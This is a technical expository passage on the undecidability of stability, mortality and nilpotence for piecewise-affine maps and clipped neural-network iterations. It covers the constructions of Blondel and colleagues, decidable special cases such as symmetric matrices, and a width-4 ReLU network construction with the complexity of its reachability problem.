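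This encoding is simpler, but the pieces touch, so there is no room to smooth out the jumps. Points near 1 also represent arbitrarily large counter values, so a mortal map may take arbitrarily long to reach the origin. The counter proof therefore covers mortality, convergence and stability but not nilpotence, which the later proof with Turing machines covers.

Blondel and colleagues did not know whether these problems stay undecidable when the number of pieces is fixed. The corresponding problem for a single starting point does, because a map with a fixed number of pieces can simulate a universal machine. They cite a result that fewer than 800 pieces are enough to make it undecidable whether a given trajectory in the plane ends at a fixed point. Simulating a universal machine doesn't help with mortality, because whether one fixed machine is mortal is a single yes-or-no question.

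### What goes wrong when the map is continuous

A continuous map cannot drop abruptly to zero at the edge of a box, so it passes through intermediate values, which may lie in other boxes. The continuous map g of the previous section sends most points outside the boxes to the corner (−1, −1), but it also has narrow ramps around each box. Take the point (0.499, 0.625), which lies just to the left of the box [1/2, 7/12] × [1/2, 3/4] and encodes nothing. The affine formula for that box would give (0.663, 0.156). At this point the box detector has fallen from 1 to 0.904, which lowers both coordinates by 0.096, so g sends the point to about (0.567, 0.060). This is inside an active box for state 1, although the instruction leads to state 2. The trajectory then continues from a transition that M never makes, and it might cycle forever even if M is mortal.

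Blondel and colleagues deal with this in two stages. They first add a coordinate that records errors, using a continuous function Z on the plane that is 0 on the active boxes and positive everywhere else. Such a function is easy to build with clipping units. The active boxes are all combinations of finitely many intervals on the u-axis with finitely many intervals on the v-axis. Each gap between neighbouring intervals contributes a bump that is zero at both ends of the gap and positive inside it, and the two unbounded outer parts of each axis contribute ramps. Z is the clipped sum of all these terms. The three-dimensional map

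(e, x) → (Z(x), g(x)),

where x is a point of the plane, then computes the machine's next step and at the same time reports whether x was outside the boxes.

The hyperplane problem is to decide whether a continuous piecewise-affine map of three-dimensional space has a trajectory whose first coordinate is always 0. The map above has such a trajectory exactly when M runs forever from some configuration, because the trajectory must keep x in the active boxes forever. The hyperplane problem is therefore undecidable.

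But the error coordinate does not record past errors. It is positive one step after x leaves the boxes and returns to 0 if x re-enters one, so a second stage is needed to make every error fatal.

### How a small error becomes fatal

The main tool is the function

h(x) = σ(2σ(x) − σ(2x)).

For |x| ≤ 1/2, neither term is clipped and the two cancel, so h(x) = 0. Between 1/2 and 1, the second term is clipped to 1, so h(x) = 2x − 1. For x ≥ 1, h(x) = 1. Negative inputs follow from h(−x) = −h(x). Applying h repeatedly to 0.9 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0, while 1 stays at 1. The distance from 1 doubles at each step until the value reaches 0, so any starting value between 0 and 1, however close to 1, reaches 0 after finitely many steps.

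A new coordinate z uses this function to remember errors. Its update rule is

Stab(z, e) = h(σ(z) − Abs(z, e)/2), where Abs(z, e) = σ(σ(e − z) − σ(e + z) + 2σ(z)).

When z = 1, Abs(1, e) is |e|, clipped at 1. For an error e between −1 and 1, this gives Stab(1, e) = h(1 − |e|/2) = 1 − |e|. So z stays at 1 if e = 0 and drops below 1 otherwise. Once z is between 0 and 1, it cannot return to 1. Abs is never negative there and h is nondecreasing, so the new value is at most h(z), and later errors can only make z fall faster. z also cannot become negative, because Abs is at most 1 and h is zero down to −1/2. By symmetry, −1 behaves like 1. Therefore, for any initial value and any errors, z is 1 at every step after the start, or −1 at every step after the start, or eventually 0. The first two cases require that no error ever occurs.

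The other coordinates must vanish along with z. The function

Sel(z, e) = σ(2h(3z/4 + e/4) − h(z))

acts as a switch. For e between −1 and 1, the number 3/4 + e/4 lies between 1/2 and 1, so Sel(1, e) = 2(1/2 + e/2) − 1 = e. When z = 0, the argument of the first h lies between −1/4 and 1/4, and Sel(0, e) = 0.

Feeding Z directly into Stab makes the separate error coordinate unnecessary, which leaves the three-dimensional map

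F(x, z) = (Sel(z, g(x)), Stab(z, Z(x))),

where Sel acts on each of the two coordinates of g(x). It is continuous and piecewise affine. Consider again the point (0.499, 0.625), now with z = 1. It misses its box by 0.001, and the bump in that gap rises with slope 48, so Z(x) = 0.048. The first two coordinates still jump to (0.567, 0.060) and continue their false run, but z falls to 0.952. Even without further errors it then takes the values 0.904, 0.808, 0.616, 0.232 and 0, and one step later the whole state is at the origin.

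If M runs forever from some configuration, the trajectory that starts at the code of that configuration with z = 1 keeps z = 1 forever, so F has none of the four properties. If M is mortal, no trajectory can keep x in the active boxes forever, so z eventually becomes 0 and the other coordinates follow, which makes F mortal. F also vanishes whenever |z| ≤ 1/3, and every trajectory enters the cube [−1, 1]³ after one step. By the equivalence for continuous maps on compact sets, F is therefore also nilpotent, globally convergent and globally asymptotically stable. Hence all four properties are undecidable for continuous piecewise-affine maps in dimension three. The original version also replaces each constant term by a multiple of z, which prepares the map for rewriting as a single clipped matrix.

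### What is decidable in which dimension

Each undecidability result extends to all higher dimensions, because we can add coordinates that the map immediately sets to zero. This was the state of knowledge on all four properties at the end of 2026.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 and higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that may jump | open | undecidable | undecidable |
| Continuous maps | decidable | open | undecidable |

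*Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* proves that a continuous map f of the line with f(0) = 0 is globally convergent exactly when f(x) < x and f(f(x)) < x for every x > 0, and f(x) > x and f(f(x)) > x for every x < 0. If f(x) ≥ x for some x > 0, then either f(y) ≥ y for all positive y, so trajectories that start on the positive side never decrease, or f has a positive fixed point. In both cases some trajectory stays away from 0. The same reasoning applies to f(f(x)).

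Both conditions are necessary. The map that sends positive x to −x/2 and negative x to −3x meets the condition on f, but it takes 1 to −1/2 and then to 3/2, so its trajectories grow. Since f and its second iterate have finitely many affine pieces, a computer can check all the inequalities. When they hold, the positive terms of any trajectory decrease, the negative terms increase, and both tend to 0. The map is then also globally asymptotically stable. Mortality and nilpotence are also decidable for these maps.

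This test fails for maps with jumps. The doubling map in the first section, for example, is globally convergent but not stable. The general one-dimensional case with jumps was open in 2001 and still is, although there has been partial progress. De Oliveira Oliveira and Tveretina (2022), in *Mortality and Edge-to-Edge Reachability are Decidable on Surfaces*, found an algorithm that decides mortality for a related class of systems, in which a point moves in a straight line across each piece of a surface. In *On the Complexity of Reachability and Mortality for Bounded Piecewise Affine Maps*, Tveretina defines a map as mortal if every trajectory eventually halts, and proves that deciding mortality is co-NP-hard for one-dimensional maps on bounded intervals.

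The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding, given pairs (αᵢ, βᵢ), whether there is a whole number x such that, for every i, x does not leave remainder αᵢ when divided by βᵢ. The constructed system tries x = 1, 2, 3, … up to the least common multiple of the βᵢ. It starts over whenever it finds a solution, so it runs forever if one exists and halts otherwise. Tveretina expects mortality to be decidable for these maps, which is compatible with co-NP-hardness, but does not prove it.

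For continuous maps of the plane, the question from 2001 also appears to be open. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, cites undecidability in dimension two for maps that may be discontinuous and in dimension three for continuous ones. The paper turns a continuous map of d-dimensional space into a controlled system with d states, so an undecidability theorem for continuous planar maps would have reduced its three states to two. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) also gives dimension three for continuous maps. The construction above has no obvious two-dimensional version, because the two half-tapes occupy two coordinates and the memory of past errors needs a third. The test for the line does not extend directly to the plane either, because it depends on the order of the real numbers,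 which the plane lacks.

### Entropy

Topological entropy, which measures how quickly the number of distinguishable trajectories grows, is another global property that no algorithm can compute. Let sₜ(ε) be the largest number of starting points such that the trajectories of any two of them are more than ε apart at some time up to t. The entropy is the limit, as ε → 0, of the growth rate lim sup (ln sₜ(ε))/t as t → ∞. A nilpotent map has entropy zero, because all trajectories coincide after a fixed number of steps. The tent map φ on [0, 1], with φ(w) = 2w up to 1/2 and φ(w) = 2(1 − w) above 1/2, has entropy ln 2, and its t-th iterate has 2ᵗ rising and falling pieces.

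Koiran (2001), in *The Topological Entropy of Iterated Piecewise Affine Maps is Uncomputable*, adds a fourth coordinate w to the three-dimensional construction and lets it follow the tent map while z = 1. This coordinate also passes through Sel, so it becomes zero when z does. If M is mortal, the whole map is nilpotent and its entropy is zero. If M runs forever from some configuration, z stays at 1 throughout that run and w can follow the tent map from any starting point in [0, 1], so the entropy is at least ln 2. Therefore no algorithm can decide whether a continuous piecewise-affine map in dimension four has entropy zero.

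No algorithm can approximate the entropy of every map with an error below half of ln 2 either, because such an estimate would distinguish the two cases. Koiran notes that a variation of the construction rules out any fixed error bound, however large. One such variation replaces the tent map with a zigzag that has more pieces and higher entropy. Koiran's paper left open whether the entropy of each individual map is a computable number, meaning that some program can produce it to any desired precision. The theorem leaves this possible, because it only excludes a single program that works for all maps.

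## Saturated-linear networks: one matrix and a clipping function

The three-dimensional map F of the previous section is a composition of many clipped layers, most of which contain constant terms. A saturated-linear system x → σ(Ax) has a single layer and no constants. As a neural network, it has one unit per coordinate, and the entry of A in row i and column j is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. Each coordinate of Ax is below −1, above 1 or in between, so in n dimensions the map has at most 3ⁿ affine pieces. Stability is nevertheless undecidable for these systems, and the proof consists of rewriting F as a single matrix followed by clipping.

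### The networks of Siegelmann and Sontag

Siegelmann and Sontag's network for simulating Turing machines stores the two halves of the tape as two stacks, each in the activation of one unit. Its units clip to [0, 1], and ρ denotes this version of the clipping function. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, while the number 0 stands for an empty stack. Every stack operation is an affine formula in q, the number that encodes the stack, clipped where necessary.

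| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| put symbol s on top | q/4 + (2s + 1)/4 |
| remove the top symbol s | 4q − (2s + 1) |
| read the top symbol | ρ(4q − 2) |
| test whether the stack is non-empty | ρ(4q) |

Clipping 4q − 2 to the interval [0, 1] gives the top symbol. When the symbol is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so 4q − 2 is at most 0. When it is 1, q is at least 3/4, so 4q − 2 is at least 1.

The machine's control state determines which operation to carry out. Multiplying each possible result by a control signal of 0 or 1 would select the right one, but a unit can only add up weighted inputs. Jordan Pollack had conjectured that a universal network needs products. Siegelmann and Sontag avoid them by using negative inputs to switch terms off. If c is 1 when the network should remove the top symbol s and 0 when it should leave the stack alone, the new value of the stack is

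ρ(ρ(4q − 2s + 3c − 4) + ρ(q − c)).

For c = 1, the first term is 4q − 2s − 1, as in the table, and the second term is zero. For c = 0, the first term is zero, because 4q − 2s − 4 is negative, and the second term is q. For example, a stack with a 1 on top of a 0 has q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. With c = 1 the formula gives 1/4, which encodes the remaining 0, and with c = 0 it leaves q at 13/16.

The universal network of 1992 has 1,058 units, and Siegelmann and Sontag reduced this to 886 in the journal version. Few of the units need to store long strings of digits. In *Three Analog Neurons Are Turing Universal*, Šíma proves that three saturated-linear units are enough for universality if all the others output only 0 or 1. One of the three can only add symbols to its stack, another can only read and remove them, and the third helps swap the two stacks when the Turing machine's head changes direction.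 According to slides on the same result, a 1995 network by Indyk needs only 25 units in total.

Siegelmann and Sontag conclude that no algorithm can decide whether a given unit in these networks ever takes the value 0, or whether x → ρ(Ax + c), for a constant vector c, ever reaches an equilibrium from a given start. If all units output only 0 or 1, both questions are decidable, because the network has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one. For a single starting point, an extra unit that starts at 1 and copies its own value at every step can supply the constant terms, so point-to-set reachability is undecidable even for one fixed matrix A.

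### Why simulation does not settle stability

Sontag conjectured in 1995 that global asymptotic stability of x → σ(Ax) is undecidable. In *Three problems on the decidability and complexity of stability* (1999), Blondel and Tsitsiklis asked more generally which functions σ make this stability undecidable. It can be decided from the eigenvalues of A if σ is linear, and by checking every state if σ takes finitely many values, since the system then has finitely many states. Blondel and Tsitsiklis noted that the simulation of Turing machines has no direct implications for stability in the saturated-linear case.

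One difficulty is that a unit that supplies constants by copying its own value never converges to 0 unless it starts there. If it starts at 0.3, for example, it stays at 0.3. So every network with such a unit is unstable, whatever machine it simulates. A reduction needs a unit that can stay at 1 forever during a correct run and goes to 0 in all other cases, as the coordinate z of the map F does.

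### Replacing the constants by multiples of z

Blondel and colleagues therefore let z take the place of the number 1. They replace each layer σ(Bx + b) of the maps g and Z, which compute the machine's next step and detect errors, with σ(Bx + bz). For example, one side of a box in the three-state machine of the earlier sections used the ramp σ(1 + 48(x − 1/2)). This becomes

σ(z + 48(x − z/2)) = σ(48x − 23z).

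For z = 1, this is the earlier ramp, with value 1 at x = 1/2 and −1 at x = 11/24. For z = −1, the system's trajectories are the negatives of those for z = 1, because σ(−s) = −σ(s) and the system no longer has constant terms.

For other values of z, the ramps are in the wrong places and the layers compute something unrelated to the machine. This is harmless because Stab takes z to 0 in finitely many steps regardless of the other coordinates, and Sel then sets those coordinates to 0 as well. Stab and Sel need no changes because both are built from σ and h(x) = σ(2σ(x) − σ(2x)), which contain no constant terms.

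The layers also have to stay in step. Computing g(x) takes several layers, and z has to arrive at Sel at the same moment as the result. A chain of units can delay z by the right number of layers, since σ does not change a number that already lies in [−1, 1]. The whole map F then has the form

F = fₖ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, with fⱼ(y) = σ(Aⱼy).

The matrices Aⱼ may be rectangular, because the layers in the middle are much wider than the three coordinates at either end.

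### One matrix for all the layers

The second step gives every layer its own block of coordinates and lets all layers work at the same time. For k = 3, the state consists of blocks y₁, y₂ and y₃, which hold the inputs of the first, second and third layers. The matrix is

```
        0     0     A₃
A  =    A₁    0     0
        0     A₂    0
```

For general k, the matrices A₁ to Aₖ₋₁ are just below the diagonal and Aₖ is in the top right corner. Each step x ↦ σ(Ax) sends every block through its layer and passes the result to the next block, with the last block passing its result to the first. The blocks take the following values over three steps.

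| Step | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| 1 | f₃(y₃) | f₁(y₁) | f₂(y₂) |
| 2 | f₃f₂(y₂) | f₁f₃(y₃) | f₂f₁(y₁) |
| 3 | f₃f₂f₁(y₁) | f₁f₃f₂(y₂) | f₂f₁f₃(y₃) |

After three steps the first block contains F(y₁), so three steps of the large system perform one step of the small one. Each layer sends 0 to 0 because it has no constants, so if y₂ and y₃ start at 0, the large system runs F. This is another reason for removing the constants first.

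From an arbitrary start, the large system runs three unrelated computations at once, each at a different stage. If F is nilpotent, with Fᵐ = 0, all three must reach 0. Applying f₁f₃f₂ to the second block m + 1 times is the same as applying f₂, then f₃, then F m times, and finally f₁. The m applications of F produce 0, and f₁ maps 0 to 0. The same regrouping works for the third block, so the large system is at the origin after 3(m + 1) steps.

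If the Turing machine is mortal, F is nilpotent, so the large system is also nilpotent and has all four properties (nilpotence, mortality, global convergence and global asymptotic stability). If the machine runs forever from some configuration, F has a trajectory with z = 1 at every step. The large system follows this trajectory and never converges to the origin, so it has none of the four properties. Hooper proved that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine is mortal, so no algorithm can decide any of the four properties for saturated-linear systems, which proves Sontag's conjecture.

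The function h is itself a small example with two layers. The first sends x to (σ(x), σ(2x)), and the second sends (p, q) to σ(2p − q). The construction gives the matrix

```
        0    2    −1
A  =    1    0     0
        2    0     0
```

Starting from (0.9, 0, 0), the system moves to (0, 0.9, 1) and then to (0.8, 0, 0). It continues through (0.6, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0) to the origin, taking two steps for each application of h. The point (1, 0, 0) moves to (0, 1, 1) and back, so the system is not stable. Without clipping, every trajectory would reach the origin within three steps, because A³ = 0. Clipping never increases a number's absolute value, but it keeps the trajectory from (1, 0, 0) going by reducing the third coordinate from 2 to 1. At 2, the third coordinate would cancel the second's contribution to the next step.

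### The price is the dimension

The state of the large system has a coordinate for every unit in every layer. With six units for each active box, the first layer alone adds 6(m − 1)n² coordinates for a machine with m states and n symbols. The theorem therefore concerns matrices of all sizes, unlike the theorems about planar and three-dimensional maps, where the dimension is fixed and only the number of pieces grows. When Löfberg transfers the theorem to controllers, the dimension of the controller's state also grows with A.

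Using a universal machine does not remove this growth, because the stability problem does not specify a starting point that could encode the program, so the matrix has to encode it. In a fixed dimension n, the map has at most 3ⁿ pieces, and the numerators and denominators of the n² matrix entries would have to encode infinitely many different machines. Blondel and colleagues left open whether stability is undecidable in some fixed dimension. They would find it somewhat surprising if it were not, since each dimension would then have an algorithm, but no single algorithm would work for all dimensions.

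### No computable limit on the time to reach the origin

A nilpotent linear map on n-dimensional space sends every point to the origin within n steps. Blondel and colleagues prove the same for polynomial maps. Each application of a nilpotent polynomial map reduces the dimension of the image until only the origin is left. The proof uses the fact that a polynomial that vanishes on an open region vanishes everywhere. Clipped maps don't have this property, since the function h, for example, is zero on [−1/2, 1/2] but not outside it.

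For infinitely many dimensions n, some nilpotent saturated-linear system needs more than 2ⁿ steps to take every starting point to the origin. Suppose instead that from some dimension k onwards, 2ⁿ steps were enough for every nilpotent system. To test a given matrix, one could add zero rows and columns until its dimension n is at least k, then check whether 2ⁿ steps take every starting point to the origin. This check is a finite computation because the map has finitely many affine pieces, so nilpotence would be decidable, which it is not. The same argument works with any computable function in place of 2ⁿ.

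Even for n = 3, the dimension alone gives no limit on the number of steps. Multiplying the first row of the 3 × 3 matrix above by a number r slightly below 1 makes two steps of the system take (x, 0, 0) to (r·h(x), 0, 0). The cycle through (1, 0, 0) disappears and the system is nilpotent, but trajectories that start near this point take many steps to move away from it. With r = 0.9, the first coordinate takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.72, 0.396 and 0 at every second step, so the trajectory reaches 0 in eight steps. With r = 0.999 it takes 20 steps, and the number grows without limit as r approaches 1. Blondel and colleagues had listed as an open question whether this can happen in a fixed dimension.

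In this family, the time the slowest trajectory takes to die out grows only like the logarithm of 1/(1 − r), so the entries of the matrix are enough to predict it. In general, no algorithm can compute from the matrix an upper bound on this time that holds for every stable system. This follows from undecidability, for the same reason that no algorithm can bound the halting time of mortal Turing machines.

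### Searching for a proof of stability

Sontag's procedure from the first section can still confirm stability whenever it holds, but no one can say beforehand how long the search will take. Let C be the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ and f(x) = σ(Ax). After the eigenvalue check, the procedure looks for an image fᵏ(C) that lies strictly inside C. Each image is a finite union of polytopes with rational corners, so a computer can calculate it exactly.

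Since f maps C into itself, each successive image of C contains the next. Once one image lies strictly inside C, all later images do too, so clipping never resumes. Trajectories that start outside C enter it in one step.

Conversely, suppose the system is globally asymptotically stable. Then there is a neighbourhood V of the origin from which no trajectory reaches the surface of the cube. Every trajectory eventually enters V. By the same compactness argument as in the first section, there is a single k such that every trajectory starting in C has entered V by step k. Hence fᵏ(C) lies strictly inside C, and the procedure stops.

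For the 3 × 3 example with r = 0.9, the procedure stops at the seventh image, where the first two coordinates are at most 0.396 in absolute value and the third is at most 0.792. In the sixth image, the third coordinate can still equal 1. For r = 1, the procedure never stops, because every image contains the cycle between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

### Unstable systems without cycles

A search can also find nonzero cycles, each of which is a finite proof that the system is unstable. For a given period k, each pattern of clipping over k steps turns the equation fᵏ(x) = x into a system of linear equations and inequalities. There are finitely many patterns for each k, so an algorithm can check k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop when it finds a nonzero solution. Blondel and colleagues credit this observation to Alexander Megretski.

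If every unstable system had a nonzero periodic trajectory, one could decide stability by searching for such a trajectory and for a proof of stability in parallel, because one of the two searches would always stop. Stability is undecidable, so some unstable systems have no nonzero periodic trajectory.

The rotation matrix from the first section, with rows (3/5, −4/5) and (4/5, 3/5), gives a simple example of a system that is not stable even though its only periodic trajectory is the origin. Rotation preserves length and clipping shortens any vector it changes, so a periodic trajectory can't involve clipping and must be periodic under the rotation alone. Only the origin is, because the rotation angle is not a rational multiple of a full turn. But every other point within distance 1 of the origin stays at the same distance forever, so the system is not stable.

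In this example an eigenvalue test detects the instability, since both eigenvalues have modulus 1. The undecidability theorem shows that other unstable systems pass this test. Some systems built from Turing machines have a matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0, so every trajectory that starts near the origin reaches it within n steps, but some trajectory that starts further away continues forever without repeating. Such a trajectory follows a run of a machine that neither halts nor returns to an earlier configuration. Neither search ever stops for these systems.

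### When the matrix is nilpotent

Blondel and colleagues prove that stability remains undecidable when A is nilpotent, meaning that some power of A is the zero matrix. Close enough to the origin, m steps of the system involve no clipping and multiply the state by Aᵐ. If the clipped system is nilpotent, some Aᵐ is therefore zero on a neighbourhood of the origin, and so zero everywhere by linearity. So only nilpotent matrices can give nilpotent systems, and an n × n matrix is nilpotent exactly when Aⁿ = 0, which is easy to check. An algorithm that decided whether systems with nilpotent matrices are nilpotent would therefore decide it for all systems, which is impossible. When A is nilpotent, all four properties coincide, because every point near the origin reaches it within n steps. Hence all four are undecidable for this class.

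Linear analysis cannot distinguish the stable systems from the unstable ones, because all the eigenvalues of every matrix in this class are 0. Without clipping, each system would reach 0 within n steps, where n is its dimension. The stable and unstable systems behave differently only when clipping occurs.

### When the matrix is symmetric

If A is symmetric, so that the connection from unit i to unit j has the same weight as the connection back, stability becomes decidable. A symmetric matrix stretches no vector by more than λ, the largest modulus of its eigenvalues, and clipping never lengthens a vector. If λ < 1, each step multiplies the state's length by at most λ, so every trajectory converges to the origin. If λ ≥ 1, the system is not asymptotically stable even near the origin. So the system is globally asymptotically stable exactly when λ < 1. The 3 × 3 example shows why this argument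 needs symmetry, since all the eigenvalues are 0 but the matrix sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 2), which is more than twice as long.

This leaves the possibility that a symmetric system converges to the origin from every start without being stable. To rule it out, Blondel and colleagues use an energy function, a quantity that decreases along trajectories. Such functions were familiar for networks of binary units, and Fogelman Soulié, Mejia and colleagues, in *Energy Functions in Neural Networks with Continuous Local Functions*, extended them to units with continuous values. For two points x and y of the cube, let

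Φ(x, y) = −xᵀAy + (|x|² + |y|²)/2,

and define the energy of a state as E(xₜ) = Φ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁).

For fixed x, Φ(x, y) equals |y − Ax|²/2 plus terms that do not depend on y. The point of the cube closest to Ax is σ(Ax), so the next state is the unique y in the cube that minimises Φ(x, y). Because A is symmetric, Φ(x, y) = Φ(y, x). Therefore

E(xₜ₊₁) = Φ(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂) ≤ Φ(xₜ₊₁, xₜ) = Φ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) = E(xₜ),

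with equality only if xₜ₊₂ = xₜ. The energy falls at every step unless the trajectory has reached a fixed point or a cycle of length two. Longer cycles are impossible, because the energy would have to return to its old value.

Now suppose that every trajectory converges to the origin. The energy has a minimum somewhere on the cube, and a trajectory that starts there cannot lose energy, so it repeats after at most two steps. A repeating trajectory can converge to the origin only if it stays there, so the origin is the only minimum and the energy is positive everywhere else. Let v be an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, short enough that no clipping occurs. The next state is μv, and the energy is (1 − μ²)|v|²/2. Since this is positive, |μ| < 1 for every eigenvalue, and the system is stable.

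For symmetric matrices, global convergence and global asymptotic stability are thus equivalent, and both can be decided from the eigenvalues. Mortality and nilpotence hold only for A = 0, because the state shrinks forever along an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue of modulus below 1 and never reaches the origin. Blondel and colleagues conjecture that convergence and stability are equivalent for all saturated-linear systems, but prove it only in the symmetric case. They also leave open whether stability is decidable for invertible matrices, and whether any of the four properties is decidable for matrices whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1.

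## A ReLU network four units wide

The saturated-linear systems of the previous section need one coordinate for every unit in every layer, so their dimension grows with the size of the Turing machine. Iterating a whole deep network avoids this because successive layers can reuse the same few units. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues proved that four units per layer are enough. For every Turing machine, they construct a ReLU network of width 4 that maps the cube [0, 1]⁴ to itself and simulates the machine when iterated. A larger machine makes the network deeper but not wider, and a universal machine gives one fixed network that can run every program.

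The computation takes only three units. The fourth is there because verifiers check a whole box of starting points, and almost no points in a box encode a tape.

### One machine step with three units

As in the planar construction, two numbers hold the two halves of the tape, with the symbols nearest the head first. The base-4 digits 1 and 3 now stand for the tape symbols 0 and 1. The half-tape 1000… has the digits 3, 1, 1, 1, … and the code 5/6, and a half-tape of all 0s has the code 1/3. The coordinate x₁ holds the left half, and x₂ holds a fixed number of digits for the machine's state, followed by the right half.

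A half-tape whose first digit is 1 has its code in [1/4, 1/2], and one whose first digit is 3 has its code in [3/4, 1]. The function

lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)

equals 1 on the first interval and 3 on the second, and rises in a straight line between them. So 4x − lead(x) removes the first digit. For x = 5/6, lead(x) is 3 and the result is 10/3 − 3 = 1/3, the code of the remaining 0s.

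Two units can compute any continuous piecewise-affine function f of one variable on a bounded interval that starts at 0. If the slope of f changes from αᵢ₋₁ to αᵢ at the point aᵢ, then

f(x) = f(0) + α₀x + Σ (αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁)·ReLU(x − aᵢ).

One unit holds ReLU(x − aᵢ) and obtains the next term by subtracting aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ and applying ReLU again. A second unit holds the running sum, plus a constant that keeps it nonnegative so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Each further bend in f needs two more layers but no more width. While these two units work on one coordinate, a third carries the other coordinate.

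The two halves also have to exchange information, because the new left half depends on the state, which x₂ stores. The exchange uses a third coordinate, x₃, as scratch space. The following order of operations works.

1. Compute from x₂ a number that identifies the state and the scanned symbol, and store it in x₃.
2. Put this number in front of the digits of x₁.
3. Copy the symbol to the left of the head from x₁ to x₃, and put it in front of the digits of x₂.
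4. Apply one function of a single variable to x₁ and another to x₂.

After step 3, each of the two coordinates contains everything needed to determine its next value, so step 4 can complete the move. These functions only have to be correct on the codes, and the gaps between codes leave room to make them continuous. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm had already published a width-3 simulation in 2025. It performs each machine step exactly on valid encodings, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on how the pieces happen to join.

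### Why a box of starting points is harder

Verifiers of neural networks usually work with boxes. To test an image classifier's robustness to small disturbances, for example, they check whether any point in a box around one image gets the wrong label. For a controller, the box contains the possible initial states. Unlike a solid box, the set of valid encodings is Cantor-like and has total length zero.

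Extra layers in front of the simulation cannot turn every point of the box into a valid encoding unless they give every point the same tape. ReLU networks compute only continuous maps, and Bournez and colleagues show that every continuous map from a convex set into the set of valid encodings is constant. Suppose such a map took different values at two points. Along the straight line between the points, some coordinate of the value would change continuously from one code to another, passing through every number in between. But there is a gap between any two codes, so some of these numbers are not codes.

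An approximate simulation does not help either. Removing a digit multiplies the coordinate and any error in it by 4, so an error can grow by a factor of more than a million in ten steps. A network of fixed size therefore cannot keep an approximate simulation accurate for an unlimited number of steps.

The invalid points therefore remain in the box, and the construction has to keep them from reaching the target. Blondel and colleagues solved a similar problem with their coordinate z, which sends the whole state to the origin after an error. They needed this because their theorem concerns the eventual behavior of every trajectory. For reachability, recording the error is enough, because the target can exclude all states with a recorded error.

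### The validity flag

The fourth coordinate, x₄, is this record. The network detects invalid digits with the function

err(x) = ReLU(3 − x − ReLU(5 − 2x − ReLU(2 − x + ReLU(1 − x)))),

which it applies to 4x₁. The whole-number part of 4x₁ is the first digit of x₁, so err has to be zero on [1, 2] and [3, 4] and positive on the rest of [0, 4]. The table evaluates it from the inside out at one point for each digit.

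| x | ReLU(1 − x) | ReLU(2 − x + …) | ReLU(5 − 2x − …) | err(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between these points, err falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1 and forms a tent of height 1/2 between 2 and 3.

An invalid trajectory can become valid again, so checking only the current digit is not enough. Take x₁ = 43/48, whose digits are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, …, and suppose the machine removes one symbol from this half at every step. The map 4x − lead(x) then produces the following values.

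| Step | x₁ | err(4x₁) | Largest error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43/48 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

From step 3 on, x₁ is the code of a half-tape full of 0s, and nothing in its value shows that the run began with an invalid digit. The network therefore stores the running maximum. If ε is the error at the current iteration, the update is

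max(x₄, ε) = x₄ + ReLU(ε − x₄).

The flag never decreases, so once it is positive it stays positive.

The error ε is the maximum of err(4x₁), the same test applied to the first tape digit in x₂, and a number that is zero only if the state digits of x₂ encode a state of M. The check comes before the machine step, so an invalid digit always raises the flag before it can affect the simulation. Four units are enough because x₁, x₂ and x₄ occupy three and the fourth can compute the error terms one after another.

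If a trajectory starts with x₄ = 0, the flag is still 0 after k iterations exactly when every digit that came to the front of either half was 1 or 3 and every state value represented an actual state. The flag does not check digits that the machine never reaches, but these are harmless, as in the mortality proof for the plane. The flag also does not make the simulation tolerant of errors, because a point very close to a valid encoding can have different digits further down, and the network will eventually read them.

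### Reachability with a time limit

Given a network of width 4, two boxes in [0, 1]⁴ and a limit T, the problem is to decide whether some point of the first box reaches the second within T iterations. Bournez and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete if T is written in unary, NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, and undecidable without a limit. The encoding matters because unary writes 5 as 11111, which makes the input at least as long as the number of steps, while a short binary input can allow exponentially many steps.

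In all their reductions, the starting box fixes the state digits of x₂ to M's initial state, sets x₃ and x₄ to 0, and leaves the tape free. The target box contains the points whose state digits belong to the accepting state and whose flag is 0. A flag of 0 means that the trajectory has followed a real run of M, so some trajectory reaches the target box exactly when M accepts some tape within the limit. The starting box does not have to be flat in x₃ and x₄. The answer would be the same if they could take any value between 0 and 1, because the simulation ignores the old value of x₃ and a positive flag never returns to 0.

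For T in unary, the reduction starts from the question of whether M accepts some input within T steps. This is NP-hard because M can be a program that checks whether its input satisfies a given Boolean formula. The reachability problem is also in NP, even though a starting point could have infinitely many digits. Once we fix which ReLUs output zero at each iteration, the conditions on the starting point are again linear inequalities. If such a system with rational coefficients is solvable, it has a rational solution of polynomial length, which a computer can check.

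Writing out the T iterations as one deep network shows that verification is NP-complete even for a single pass through a feedforward network of width 4. Deciding whether every point of the starting box lands in the target is coNP-complete, so "no" answers have short proofs.

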